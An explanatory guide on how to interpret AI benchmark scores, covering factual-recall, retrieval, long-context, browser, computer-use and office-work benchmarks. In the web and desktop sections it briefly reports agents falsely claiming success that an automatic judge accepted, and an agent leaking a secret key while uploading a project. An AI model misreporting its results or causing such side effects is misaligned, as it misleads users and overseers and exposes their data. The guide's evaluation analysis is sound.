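A model that is usually right could score 55.6 because of the selection rule alone, so that score doesn't mean the model gets 44% of its users' questions wrong.

Suppose that 90% of the factual questions people ask are easy, and a model gets 99% of those right. The other 10% are hard, and it gets 40% of those right. In ordinary use its accuracy is

0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 40% = 93.1%

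Now a trainer takes four answers to each question from models of the same ability and keeps the question only if at least one answer is wrong. An easy question survives with probability 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. A hard one survives with probability 1 − 0.40⁴, or about 97%. Hard questions were 10% of the original set, but they are 73% of what remains. The model's score on the remaining questions is

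0.27 × 99% + 0.73 × 40% = 56%

The error rate has risen from 7% to 44%, although the model is no worse at either kind of question. The success rates here are invented, and real questions don't fall neatly into two groups. But correcting the error rate would require putting the discarded questions back, because easy and hard questions can be about the same topic and reweighting by topic would not separate them.

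A benchmark can start from real users' interests and still not match real use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) collected questions that reflect what many users want to know, then kept only those that were difficult for models. The topics may still resemble real use, but the questions are harder overall.

The scoring formula is another reason not to subtract a SimpleQA score from 100. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline number is usually an F-score, which combines the share of all questions that the model got right (*c*) with the share it got right among those it attempted (*p*):

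F = 2 × *c* × *p* / (*c* + *p*)

In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar F-scores (38.4 and 35.0), but GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 36.1% for Claude. GPT-4o attempted almost every question, while Claude declined to answer about a third. The share of incorrect responses is more useful than the F-score to anyone who cares more about false statements than about missing answers.

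SimpleQA is still useful for comparing how well models recall obscure facts and whether they decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer. "Recall of obscure facts" would be a much better label for its scores than "question answering" or "factuality".

### How nDCG@10 scores a ranking

In a retrieval test, the system gets a query and a collection of documents, called the corpus, and ranks the documents by how relevant they seem. The benchmark's makers have already decided which documents are relevant to each query. These decisions are called relevance judgments.

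The most common measure is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. A relevant document earns less the further down the list it appears. If *r*ᵢ is 1 when the document at rank *i* is relevant and 0 when it isn't, then

DCG@10 = *r*₁ / log₂(2) + *r*₂ / log₂(3) + … + *r*₁₀ / log₂(11)

and

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / the highest DCG@10 possible for that query

Suppose a query has three relevant documents, and a system puts them at ranks 2, 4 and 15. The document at rank 2 contributes 1 / log₂(3) = 0.631, the one at rank 4 contributes 1 / log₂(5) = 0.431, and the one at rank 15 adds nothing, so the total is 1.062. A perfect system would put the three at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. The score is therefore 1.062 / 2.131 = 0.50, which most papers would print as 50.

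The system found two of the three relevant documents in its top ten, so its recall@10, the percentage of relevant documents found, is 67%. Moving those two documents up to ranks 1 and 2 would raise nDCG@10 from 50 to 77 and leave recall@10 unchanged. An nDCG@10 of 50 doesn't mean that half of users would get a correct answer. If either of the two documents contained the answer, a language model reading all ten results might answer correctly every time.

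### What to look up for a retrieval score

The first thing to check is the corpus. Finding a page among 50 is easier than among 50,000, and a system that does well on encyclopedia articles may do badly on contracts. The queries matter as much, since a few words typed into a search engine are very different from a long description of a broken robot.

A reader should then check how the test defines a relevant document. Depending on the test, a relevant document may contain the answer or only help someone work it out. The two kinds of test measure different abilities, even if both are scored with nDCG@10.

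The judgments may also be incomplete. Nobody can read a large corpus for every query, so benchmark makers usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant. In the example above, suppose the document at rank 1 was useful but no annotator had read it. With a corrected judgment, there would be four relevant documents, three of them in the top ten, and the score would be 80 instead of 50. Incomplete judgments especially lower the scores of new systems that find good documents the annotators didn't read.

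Finally, an average can weight each dataset equally or each query equally. BRIGHT, a retrieval benchmark with 12 datasets, weights datasets equally. Its best early model averaged 22.5 this way and would have averaged 22.7 with queries weighted equally, so the choice hardly matters there. It matters much more when datasets differ greatly in size, as LegalBench's tasks do.

### What BEIR and MTEB included

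*BEIR* (2021) did much to define what a "retrieval" score meant. It combined 18 public datasets from different retrieval tasks and subject areas, because earlier studies had often tested systems in one narrow setting. Among the ten systems it compared, BM25, a decades-old method that matches words in the query with words in the documents, performed well against several newer neural ones.

*MTEB* (2022) tests embedding models, which turn a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The 2022 version covered eight tasks in 112 languages, with up to 15 datasets per task. Retrieval was only one of the eight, and no model was best at all of them. A model could therefore get a high overall score because it was good at another task, such as sorting texts into categories. *MMTEB* (2025) added separate multilingual, English and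 programming versions, so the name "MTEB" is now even less specific.

Someone who sees "MTEB" beside a retrieval claim should check which version was used and whether the score covers only the retrieval datasets. Even in those datasets, most queries are fairly easy. According to *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024), they are mainly requests for facts, and the right document tends to share words or an obvious meaning with the query.

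### BRIGHT: queries that need reasoning

Su and colleagues built BRIGHT from 1,384 queries whose connection to the relevant documents is less obvious. Seven of its 12 datasets use posts from the question site StackExchange, on subjects from biology to robotics. In these seven, a passage counts as relevant if an accepted or popular answer linked to its web page and three annotators agreed that it helps to answer the question. In the other five, which cover programming and mathematics, a relevant document might be a solved problem that uses the same theorem as the query, even if one problem is about card games and the other about delivery routes.

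BRIGHT's single average thus combines several definitions of "relevant". The judgments are also incomplete, because a helpful page counts as irrelevant if no answer linked to it.

When Su and colleagues tested 13 models on BRIGHT, the best scored 22.5. The model then at the top of the MTEB leaderboard scored 18.3 on BRIGHT, compared with 59.0 on MTEB's retrieval datasets.

Systems have improved a lot since then, mostly by reasoning about the query before they search. *Learning When to Think* (2026) reports 34.7 for a retriever that can do this, against 28.9 for the best one that doesn't. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), an agent that uses the language model GPT-5.4-mini and can search repeatedly reached 53.4. That score is for the whole agent, so a company that plans to run one quick search per question should not expect a similar result.

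### LIMIT: combinations of documents

A search with an embedding model returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a search using vectors of a fixed length can't return the right documents for every possible query.

Suppose a corpus has *n* documents, and users might want any set of *k* of them. Each wanted document has to score higher than each unwanted one by at least 2γ, so that small errors don't change the result. Then the vectors need at least

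*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

numbers each, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents. The proof is short. Every set needs its own query vector, the query vectors for any two sets must be at least 2γ apart, and there is only room for so many such points in *d* dimensions.

With γ = 0.1, a model needs vectors of at least 52 numbers to be able to return any set of 10 documents from a million, which is well within current sizes. To return any set of 1,000, it needs at least 3,296 numbers, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. Real models would need more than the minimum because they also have to learn their vectors from ordinary text.

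To test this, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, which has 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two relevant documents, drawn from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. The task is simple, but the best embedding models struggled to get 20% of the relevant documents into their top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect.

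The theorem doesn't fully explain these failures. Weller and colleagues also made a version with only the 46 relevant documents. Vectors of 12 numbers can represent all its pairs when fitted directly to the right answers, but the models they tested used vectors of at least 1,024 numbers and still failed. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) uses LIMIT to study this difference between what vectors can represent and what models learn.

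LIMIT is also evidence about single-vector retrievers, which represent each document with one vector, rather than about retrieval in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly. In *No More K-means* (2026), single-vector models put fewer than 5% of the relevant documents in their top five on LIMIT, while a method with several vectors per document put 78.6% there. *Latent Terms* (2026) also found that single-vector models did very poorly and that BM25 did well.

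BM25's advantage depends on the documents' wording. When Weller and colleagues changed only the items in the small version's documents, replacing them with synonyms such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most of the embedding models.

### NoLiMa: long texts without shared words

Some "retrieval" tests require the model to find a fact in one very long text, with no search engine involved. In the usual version, researchers hide a sentence in the text and ask about it in similar words, so the model can look for matching words.

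In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed most of the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to supply the fact that the opera house is in Dresden and use it to connect the question to the hidden sentence, which is surrounded by thousands of irrelevant lines.

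*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, Adobe Research) tested 13 models advertised as able to handle at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The paper's results table also gives each model an effective length, the longest text on which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. This was 8,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 2,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google advertised as able to handle two million.

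Those models are now old, and some newer ones do much better on related tests. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted NoLiMa to texts of 10,000 to a million characters. In one version, a second hidden sentence states the connecting fact, and the model has to cite both sentences. GPT-5 cited the main sentence 95.1% of the time and the connecting one 98.6% of the time, while GPT-4o cited them 71.3% and 20.9% of the time. This version differs from the original test because the text supplies a fact the model would otherwise have to know, but the results suggest that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to current large models.

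Small models still have the problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 17.2% on NoLiMa and 77.0% on another question-answering test, both with texts of 32,000 tokens. Someone could publish either score as "long-context question answering".

### From a component score to a system score

Suppose a company buys a retriever that finds the needed passage for 90% of questions. When it does, the language model gives the right answer 80% of the time. The whole system's accuracy is neither 90% nor 80%. If *f* is the share of questions for which the retriever finds the passage, *a* is the accuracy on those questions and *m* is the accuracy on the rest, then

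system accuracy = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *m*

The first part is 0.90 × 80% = 72%. If the system always fails without the passage, the overall accuracy is also 72%. If it always succeeds without the passage, the overall accuracy is 82%. People who multiply only the two numbers are assuming that *m* is zero.

Testing the language model without any documents can overestimate *m*, because a failed search can leave the model less accurate than no search. *LiveBrowseComp* let six models search a collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The models solved 6.2% of the questions on average, counting the best of four attempts. With no search, they had solved 26.1%. The irrelevant documents apparently led them away from answers they already knew. For the company's system, using 26.1% rather than 6.2% for *m* changes the result by only two points,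 because the retriever rarely fails. If it failed half the time, the difference would be ten points.

The 80% has to come from a test in which the model reads the passages this retriever returns, including the irrelevant ones. A reading test that supplies one clean passage will probably give a higher score.

Banerjee and colleagues measured both stages on questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. The retriever searched 609 articles, cut into 6,296 passages, and returned the ten passages that seemed most relevant. A seller could report the retriever's success rate as 82%, the share of questions for which those ten passages included at least one needed fact, or as 19%, the share for which they included all of them.

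The researchers then had three models answer 50 of the questions, once with the ten passages and once with all the needed articles plus 20 irrelevant ones.

| Model | Accuracy with the ten retrieved passages | Accuracy with the needed articles supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

Neither retrieval score predicts GPT-5's 60% when multiplied by 86%, its accuracy when it has every fact. The 82% score gives 71%, and the 19% score gives 16%. If the 19% holds for these 50 questions, and so does the 86%, GPT-5 must also have correctly answered about 54% of the questions with missing facts. It may have guessed, remembered the news, or found the same fact in an unlabelled passage.

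With 50 questions, each accuracy score has a standard error of five to seven points, but the gaps of 26 to 34 points are too large to be luck. Three open-weight models also had gaps of 13 to 36 points on 200 questions. The comparison measures how much accuracy the models lost because they had to search the full collection in the first condition. It doesn't show that reading long texts always beats retrieval, since the models in the second condition didn't have to do that search.

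Better retrieval doesn't always help this much. Su and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer BRIGHT's StackExchange questions and then grade the answers. The answers scored 77.7 with no documents, 79.6 with documents from the best retriever and 81.8 with the documents that annotators had marked as relevant. That retriever's nDCG@10 on these questions was about 23, yet raising it to 100 would have added only about two points to the answers' score. The model could already answer most of the questions from memory. A company whose questions concern its own unpublished documents can't count on that, so a retriever with the same nDCG@10 could cause its product to give many wrong answers.

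## Checking a browser, desktop or office score

A "browser" or "computer use" score measures a system that looks at a page or screen, clicks or types, looks at the result, and repeats this until it decides it has finished. The label doesn't specify what the system had to achieve or how it was allowed to do it, and these details can change the score greatly. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a score of 83.5% on one desktop benchmark but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in that benchmark's successor.

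### What to look up

The first things to check are the operating system and the applications or websites used in the test. A company that uses Windows and Microsoft Office will learn something from a test on Linux with free software, but it can't assume the score applies to its own software.

The next thing to check is task length, which reports give in human working time or in steps. A step is usually one round of looking at the screen and acting on it.

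It also matters how the agent is allowed to reach the goal. To fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet, for example, an agent could click on each cell and type, or it could write Python code that edits the file directly. If the test checks only the finished file, either method can pass, but passing with a script isn't evidence that the agent can operate a spreadsheet program.

A reader should also find out whether the environment is live or frozen. In a live test, the agent visits real websites, which can change from one week to the next. In a frozen test, it works on copies that the testers host. Every model is then tested on the same pages, but someone has to build each copy, which keeps the number of sites small.

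Most of these benchmarks score the end state, such as the finished file or the submitted form, and ignore the steps that led to it. An agent can reach the right end state and still do damage on the way. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of long desktop tasks, describes an agent that uploads a code project as instructed but leaks a secret key with it. The paper reports such side effects separately from the main score.

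The last thing to check is the scaffold, including any step limit. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a desktop benchmark, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. At the 100-step limit, Claude Opus 4.5 scores from 66.0% to 76.3%, depending on the scaffold.

Scaffolds also differ in cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 web tasks with two scaffolds. The model scored 40.0% with one, which cost $1,577, and 36.7% with the other, which cost $246. The difference in score is ten tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

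### Acting on websites and finding facts

"Browser" scores cover two different abilities. One is operating a site, such as changing a hotel booking by filling in forms, setting filters and pressing the right button. The other is finding obscure facts, which requires good searches and reading many pages but may not involve any form other than the search box.

Four well-known benchmarks divide along this line. WebArena, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web are meant to test acting on sites, while BrowseComp tests finding facts.

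| Benchmark | Websites | Tasks | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies of six sites, hosted by the testers | 812, from 241 templates | Programs that check the final state |
| WebVoyager | 15 live sites | Generated by a language model from older tasks | A language model that reads the screenshots and the agent's reply |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 live sites | 300, many of them written by crowd workers | People, or a language model that reads selected screenshots |
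| BrowseComp | The open web | Questions whose answers are hard to find | A match with the correct answer |

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, an average of more than three tasks per template. An agent that can't handle one template will probably fail several tasks, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests, and a score on it is less precise than a score on 812 unrelated tasks. The task counts come from a comparison on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website, and the number of sites comes from Sun and colleagues.

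BrowseComp scores depend on how many agents work on a question. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% when one agent works alone and 93.3% when several work together. A model can also score higher by answering some questions from memory instead of searching. Neither score is evidence that Mythos 5 could change a delivery address on a shopping site.

### From 90% to 30%

By early 2025, several web agents had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the agents were really that good.

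A deliberately simple agent succeeded 51% of the time on a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. It can only write a Google query, open one of the results and look for the answer there. About half of this benchmark for agents that act on websites could therefore be solved by searching and reading.

The researchers then built Online-Mind2Web. They started with 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection written by crowd workers, and found that 47% either no longer worked or had outdated solutions. The final 300 tasks consist of 167 from that collection, 24 that they rewrote, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones on popular sites. On a sample of 100 of these, the simple search agent solved 22% overall, nearly half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones.

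Six agents each attempted all 300 tasks. They started each task on the right website and were told not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt from the screenshots and the list of actions, and a third settled disagreements.

OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of them was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Browser Use, also among those four, scored 30.0%. Its reported score on WebVoyager was close to 90%, as was Operator's, so WebVoyager did not show the very large difference between them.

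The two tests differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. The tasks were harder and covered nine times as many sites. Human judges replaced WebVoyager's automatic one, which reads the agent's final reply and often passed agents that falsely reported success. The ban on Google also removed a shortcut. The ban suits a test of how well an agent navigates websites, but a user who wants a train time won't care whether the agent found it through Google. The 30% is therefore a better estimate of the skill that the label "web agent" suggests than of how often these agents would have satisfied a user.

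Xue and colleagues left sites with strong bot protection out of Online-Mind2Web, though real users' agents will run into them. Most of the tasks are also short. A person needs at most ten steps for 226 of the 300, and the agents did much worse on the longer ones. Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved 90.4% of the tasks that take up to five steps, but 56.3% of all tasks.

These agents are old, and current ones would probably score much higher. The comparison is still a good reason to check whether a "browser" benchmark contains tasks that one search can solve.

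### When the scorer is wrong

Automatic scoring can also make an agent look worse than it is. Xue and colleagues reproduce results from AgentRewardBench, a dataset in which people judged agents' runs on several web benchmarks. For WebArena, these human judgements can be compared with the scores from the benchmark's own rules.

| Model | Success according to people | Success according to WebArena's rules |
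|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

On balance, the rules rejected nearly half of Claude's successes, and they ranked GPT-4o behind Qwen2.5-VL, although people ranked it well ahead. People also judged that about a fifth of the runs the rules accepted were failures.

A language model judge is more flexible, but the score then depends on which model is used. On Online-Mind2Web, Operator's success rate was 71.8% with GPT-4o as the judge and 58.3% with o4-mini, using the same method on the same attempts. Readers comparing two web agents that score a few points apart should check that the same model judged both.

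### What OSWorld contains

OSWorld tests an agent on tasks in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP, on a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. It comes from XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. It has 369 tasks, but eight need Google Drive and often fail to start, so XLANG Lab lets testers leave them out and run the other 361.

One reviewer at Epoch AI categorised each of those 361 tasks, and a second checked a random sample. They found the tasks realistic but simple. In one, the agent must duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and in another it must make the background of an image green without changing the object in front. The median task needs six clicks, keystrokes or text entries, and only about 12% need more than 20. About a third of the tasks involve more than one application.

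Around 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent gets credit for these by reporting that they can't be done. In the original study, college students completed about 72% of the tasks, taking a median of two minutes per task. The best systems now score well above 72%, but some of the students were probably using programs like GIMP for the first time.

Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the cells of a spreadsheet are too big. The scoring program accepts any lower zoom level, even 10%, which makes the sheet unreadable. If a similar share of tasks is still faulty, small differences between systems that score around 90% may reflect those faults more than differences in ability.

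### How much of it needs a mouse

Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, can be done entirely by typing commands in a terminal. One such task is to force a frozen program to quit from the command line. In a further 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Spreadsheet tasks are the clearest case, because ready-made Python packages can edit the files.

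That leaves 55% of the tasks. The total score can't show how well a system did on them, but the formula for limits on part of a benchmark gives a minimum. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld. Even if it solved every task that needs little clicking, its success rate on the rest must have been at least

(0.86 − 0.45) / 0.55 = 75%

When Epoch AI wrote its review, the best score was almost 70%, so the score on those tasks could have been as low as 45%. As scores have risen, scripting has become a much weaker explanation for them.

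The leaderboard that Yutori copies has a column showing whether a system could use coding actions. Fable 5 couldn't, while the top entry, an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that scored 90.2%, could. The column describes the tools a system received but doesn't show how it solved the tasks. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though it had no coding tool.

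Whether this matters depends on the buyer. Someone who wants a finished spreadsheet has no reason to object to a script. A company with an old stock-control program that can be used only through its windows needs an agent that can click, and should ask for a separate score on the 55%.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage an agent gains from writing code doesn't always carry over to tasks users set themselves. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set their own tasks on a Windows or Ubuntu computer, watched two anonymous agents attempt each one, and picked the better agent. CoAct-1, which writes code as well as clicking, had scored about 60% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the users' own tasks, people judged CoAct-1 correct 41.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 52.0%. The researchers found that agents with extra tools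 often chose the wrong tool or misused it. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

### Whether Linux matters

OSWorld uses Ubuntu and LibreOffice, though far more people use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI thinks this probably matters little. Developers have more reason to train their models on popular systems, so a score on Linux may even understate what a model can do on Windows. Epoch AI also cites a study in which training on data from two operating systems gave better results on one of them than training on that system's data alone.

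In the same study, however, a model trained only on another operating system did worse than one trained on the system it had to use. Epoch AI's argument therefore depends on developers training on all the main systems, which it suspects they do. Running the same tasks on Windows and Linux would be a direct test. OSWorld has 43 extra Windows tasks, but they aren't part of the 369.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) adds less familiar versions of Linux and rarer applications. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro. But the new tasks use an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and most have many dependent stages, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7-point drop, if any, is due to the less familiar software.

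This evidence suggests that the operating system is a minor concern for an ordinary Windows office. Specialised software is a bigger concern, because nothing in OSWorld resembles a hospital's booking system or a bank's trading screen.

### Websites and instructions that changed

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live websites. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that some of these sites changed in the benchmark's first 15 months. Some began to block agents as bots, the car rental company Budget added a check that visitors were human, and speedtest.net removed the export function that one task required. The same agent might therefore have passed these tasks in 2024 and failed them in 2025.

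The makers also hadn't foreseen some valid solutions. They had marked the task of changing a code editor's background as impossible because the editor has no setting for it. Some models found an extension that changed the background, and the scoring program counted them as wrong.

A team of about ten people spent two months fixing roughly 300 reported problems in OSWorld and released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the scoring programs and reworded tasks only when it had to. Epoch AI says the update affected most of the instructions and that another 10% changed afterwards. On either account, a rise in scores since early 2025 reflects both better models and repairs to the test.

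The name "OSWorld" doesn't show which version a score comes from, because many people still use it for the revised benchmark. XLANG Lab says some groups had also edited tasks on their own computers to get higher scores. The lab now runs agents itself and lists these verified results separately from the ones developers report. A buyer should prefer the verified list and check the date of each result.

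### OSWorld 2.0 under the same label

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original.

One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find the receipts in an email account, match them to charges at a bank, recover an employee's details from an earlier report and fill in an old web form. While it works, an email arrives that changes what it should claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, who is simulated by a language model given a fixed set of facts. The benchmark itself hosts 31 sites, including all those used in this task, which avoids the trouble OSWorld had with live websites.

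Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, all applied to the final state. The completion rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. The partial score also gives credit for checkpoints passed in unfinished tasks.

The table compares six models on both benchmarks. Four of the OSWorld-Verified scores come from the official results, dated March to June 2026. The other two come from *OSWorld 2.0*, for Claude Opus 4.8, and R&D World, for GPT-5.5. The OSWorld 2.0 scores come from the benchmark makers' own runs.

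| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

All of these numbers could appear in a table under "Computer use". On OSWorld-Verified, the bottom four models are within about three points of one another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is last. On OSWorld 2.0, its partial score is nearly twice that of the other three. Settings may explain some of this difference, since Sonnet ran at its highest reasoning level and Qwen ran with reasoning off. Still, a company choosing among the four could not have predicted such a difference on long tasks from their OSWorld-Verified scores.

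Part of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6% comes from the strict rule for completing a task. If a task has 27 checkpoints and a system has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it will complete only 0.95²⁷, or 25%, of such tasks. Real checkpoints aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly reliable system can have a low completion rate. Opus 4.8 was less reliable than the system in this example, since its average partial score on the tasks it didn't complete works out to about 43%.

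Scores also depend on task length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that analysis completed a task that takes a person more than about two and three-quarter hours. The researchers found that the agents could usually operate the programs but forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked and didn't check their work.

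OSWorld 2.0 is broader than the original in most respects, but its coverage is uneven. Research, education and creative work make up over 40% of the tasks. Only ten tasks change while the agent is working, and only six test whether it asks the user for help. With six tasks, one success or failure moves the completion rate by 17 points, so the benchmark can't measure how good a model is at asking questions. About 90% of the tasks come from trained annotators, who often learned the software from tutorials. *OSWorld 2.0* explains that interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were expensive.

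The new benchmark doesn't settle whether agents work by clicking or by other routes, either. In its makers' tests, agents saw only screenshots and acted through the screen, yet 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, file operations and direct calls to other software. Opus 4.7's effort was split evenly between those and clicking. The analysis of particular difficulties, such as a pop-up that keeps moving, therefore has a separate "untested" category for agents that got around the difficulty or never reached it.

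### One name, several tests

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June, but the newer ones are hard to compare. Steel.dev, which tracks published results for AI agents, lists a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. Those come from a version released in August, and Anthropic said it had modified some tasks and their grading. GPT-6 Astra's partial score of 72.6% and Gemini 4 Argon's 69.2% cover only the tasks that work offline, and Gemini 4 Argon's is the best of three runs.

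Sites also differ in which of the two scores they use. Epoch AI charts completion rates, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score. Comparing Opus 4.8's 20.6% from one page with Astra's 72.6% from another suggests an improvement of 52 points. The difference between their partial scores is only about 18 points, and some of that may come from the different version and set of tasks. Anthropic's "Computer use" score for Fable 5.2 comes from another version, OSWorld 2.1.

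Changes to the scaffold can be just as hard to spot. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that lets an agent type commands directly into the OSWorld 2.0 computer, while the benchmark makers' main runs typically used screen actions alone. The paper also uses Qwen 3.7 Plus to play the user and do the model-based part of the grading, where the benchmark makers used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The resulting score is useful for judging the scaffold, but it isn't directly comparable with the official results.

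Developers also improve their own tools between announcements. R&D World notes that Anthropic's mid-2026 OSWorld scores reflect a repaired zoom tool and an output limit raised from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. Any improvement over Anthropic's earlier scores may therefore come partly from these changes rather than from a better model.

### What office benchmarks leave out

An "office" score can come from a test of office programs or from a test of the work people do in offices. OfficeBench is mainly the first kind. The agent moves information between documents, spreadsheets, emails and calendars, as almost any office worker does. In TheAgentCompany, the agent does jobs from programming to human resources at a simulated small software company. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test whole pieces of professional work, which take a person hours or days.

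| Benchmark | Whose work | What the agent starts with | What it produces | Can it ask anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeBench | Office workers in general | An instruction and some files | Edited files, emails, calendar entries | No |
| TheAgentCompany | Staff of one software company | The company's files, code and chat system | Code, documents, updated records | Yes, simulated colleagues |
| GDPval | Occupations that contribute a lot to US GDP | A request, usually with reference files | A finished document, spreadsheet or similar product | No |
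| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers on the website Upwork | A client's brief and files | A finished project | No |

Suppose a manager asks for "the sales figures for the board" and doesn't say whether to include the Canadian subsidiary. An employee would ask, but an agent in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index has to find the answer in the files or guess. A good score on either benchmark is evidence that a system can do well-specified work, and a company whose managers write vague requests should expect worse results. This gap is common, since the study of 43 agent benchmarks found that they largely leave out interacting with other people.

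The inputs also narrow what the tests cover. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the material. TheAgentCompany leaves more of that to the agent but covers only one kind of employer. None of the four is the broadest in every respect. GDPval covers more occupations, while TheAgentCompany includes more of the work between the request and the finished product.

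People grade the work in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. This suits products that a program can't easily check, such as a design or a report, but it makes every new score expensive, so other publishers have made cheaper versions. One of these is GDPval-AA v2, on which Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 points and Claude Opus 5 at 1,824. These scores aren't percentages of tasks, so they can't be compared with GDPval results.

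### What Agents' Last Exam found untested

Sun and colleagues matched these benchmarks to the 55 subfields of digital work in Agents' Last Exam. GDPval covers 16 of the 55 and the Remote Labor Index covers 14, which leaves 39 and 41 untested. The paper's table shows that 16 and 14 are the numbers covered, though one sentence in the paper could be read as saying they are the numbers untested. Together the two benchmarks cover at most 30 subfields, so at least 25 have no tasks in either.

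That result is striking for two of the broadest work benchmarks available, but the count treats every subfield equally. GDPval selects occupations by their share of the economy, and 16 large subfields could easily matter more to a buyer than 39 small ones.

Agents' Last Exam was built around its own list of 55 subfields, so it covers all of them. Its 1,490 tasks run on Linux or Windows and are mostly based on projects that professionals had completed at work. Only about 150 of the tasks are public, and these come in three levels of difficulty. The middle level has 55 tasks, one for each subfield. A score on that level is evidence about digital work in general, but a law firm or an architect's office would find only one task from its own field.

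In the first results, the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully solved 24.0% of the public tasks. Its success rate was 38.1% at the easiest level and zero at the hardest. Scores also varied with the scaffold, from 19.1% to 24.0% across five scaffolds with GPT-5.5 and from 13.2% to 20.4% across three with Claude Opus 4.7.

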